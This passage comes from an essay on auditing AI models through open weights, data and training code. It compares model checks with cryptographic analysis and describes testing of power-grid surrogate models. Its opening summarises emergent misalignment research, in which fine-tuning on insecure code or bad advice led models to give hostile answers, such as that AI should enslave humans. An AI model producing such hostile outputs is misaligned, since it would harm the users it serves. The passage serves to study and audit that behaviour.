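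With emergent misalignment, reviewers can see exactly what is wrong with the data and still fail to predict its effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples explained that the insecure code was for a class.

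The size of the effect varied greatly between models, but later work has confirmed and extended it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in one with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change. Before 2025, a reviewer who found thousands of insecure programs in a training set would probably have tested only the model's programming. Now that the effect is known, the reviewer has good reason to test for hostility too.

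### A fault that openness exposed

Tests of AI models for power grids show what reviewers can do with the right parts of a model's training recipe. Grid operators must decide how much power each station should generate to meet demand cheaply and within physical limits. Neural networks can estimate the answer faster than a full calculation. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) checks whether these estimates depend on how a user describes the grid. Listing the same power lines in a different order or renumbering the connection points doesn't change the grid, so it shouldn't change the answer.

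They wrote 13 tests of this kind and applied them to 17 systems. Two were trained models that had been released, and the other 15 were designs with random weights. Every system failed at least six tests. For one released model, GridSFM-Open, reordering the rows changed the generating cost implied by its predictions by a median of 23.4 per cent.

Peng and Nair then read the program that prepares the grid data for GridSFM-Open. They found an indexing bug and three poor choices, one of which made the description of the grid's loops depend on the order of the rows. When they replaced the affected intermediate values with consistent ones in one example, a measure of the discrepancy fell from about 30 to 0.00005. They could not show that a corrected model would work, because nobody had tested a repaired version, and a model may have adapted to the faulty inputs and need retraining.

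Peng and Nair say that the code and a training recipe would have let them test the design only with random weights. To test what the model had learned, they also needed the trained weights and exact details of how the software prepares its inputs. With access to both, outsiders were able to find faults, trace them to particular pieces of code and suggest repairs.

The case was unusually favourable in two respects. Peng and Nair had a clear definition of failure, which most questions about a chatbot lack, because the same grid must get the same answer. The faults they located were also in ordinary human-written code, so they did not have to interpret the weights. They caution that passing all 13 tests would not prove that a model always gives consistent answers. Comparison with random weights showed that training had usually made the inconsistencies larger, but did not explain why.

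### Checks that the recipe restores

Anyone can regenerate the AES S-box from its formula. An exactly reproducible training run allows the same check on a model's weights, but it takes far more computation and confirms only their origin, whereas regenerating the S-box also confirms its proven resistance to a known attack.

Publishing the training data and code also lets outsiders test a developer's statements about the data, as IBM's published requirements let them test its statements about the MARS table. If a developer says it removed test answers or texts about dangerous viruses, outsiders can search the data for what remains. They can't do this for most open-weight models, because the data isn't published.

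Cryptographers also learn about a cipher by changing it, as Biham and Shamir did with DES. With the full training data and code, researchers can remove a group of documents, retrain the model and see what difference the documents made. Small models make this affordable, and they may be somewhat like versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. Ai2 reports that it predicted the test score of its fifth and largest model to within 0.3 points by fitting a trend line to the scores of the four smaller ones. But nobody has shown that hidden behaviours follow such a smooth trend, so a small model behaving well is weak evidence that a large one will.

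The training data and code provide no counterpart to the calculation that limits differential trails in AES for every possible message. They show how the model was made, but a reviewer still has to run it on a question to find out how it will answer.
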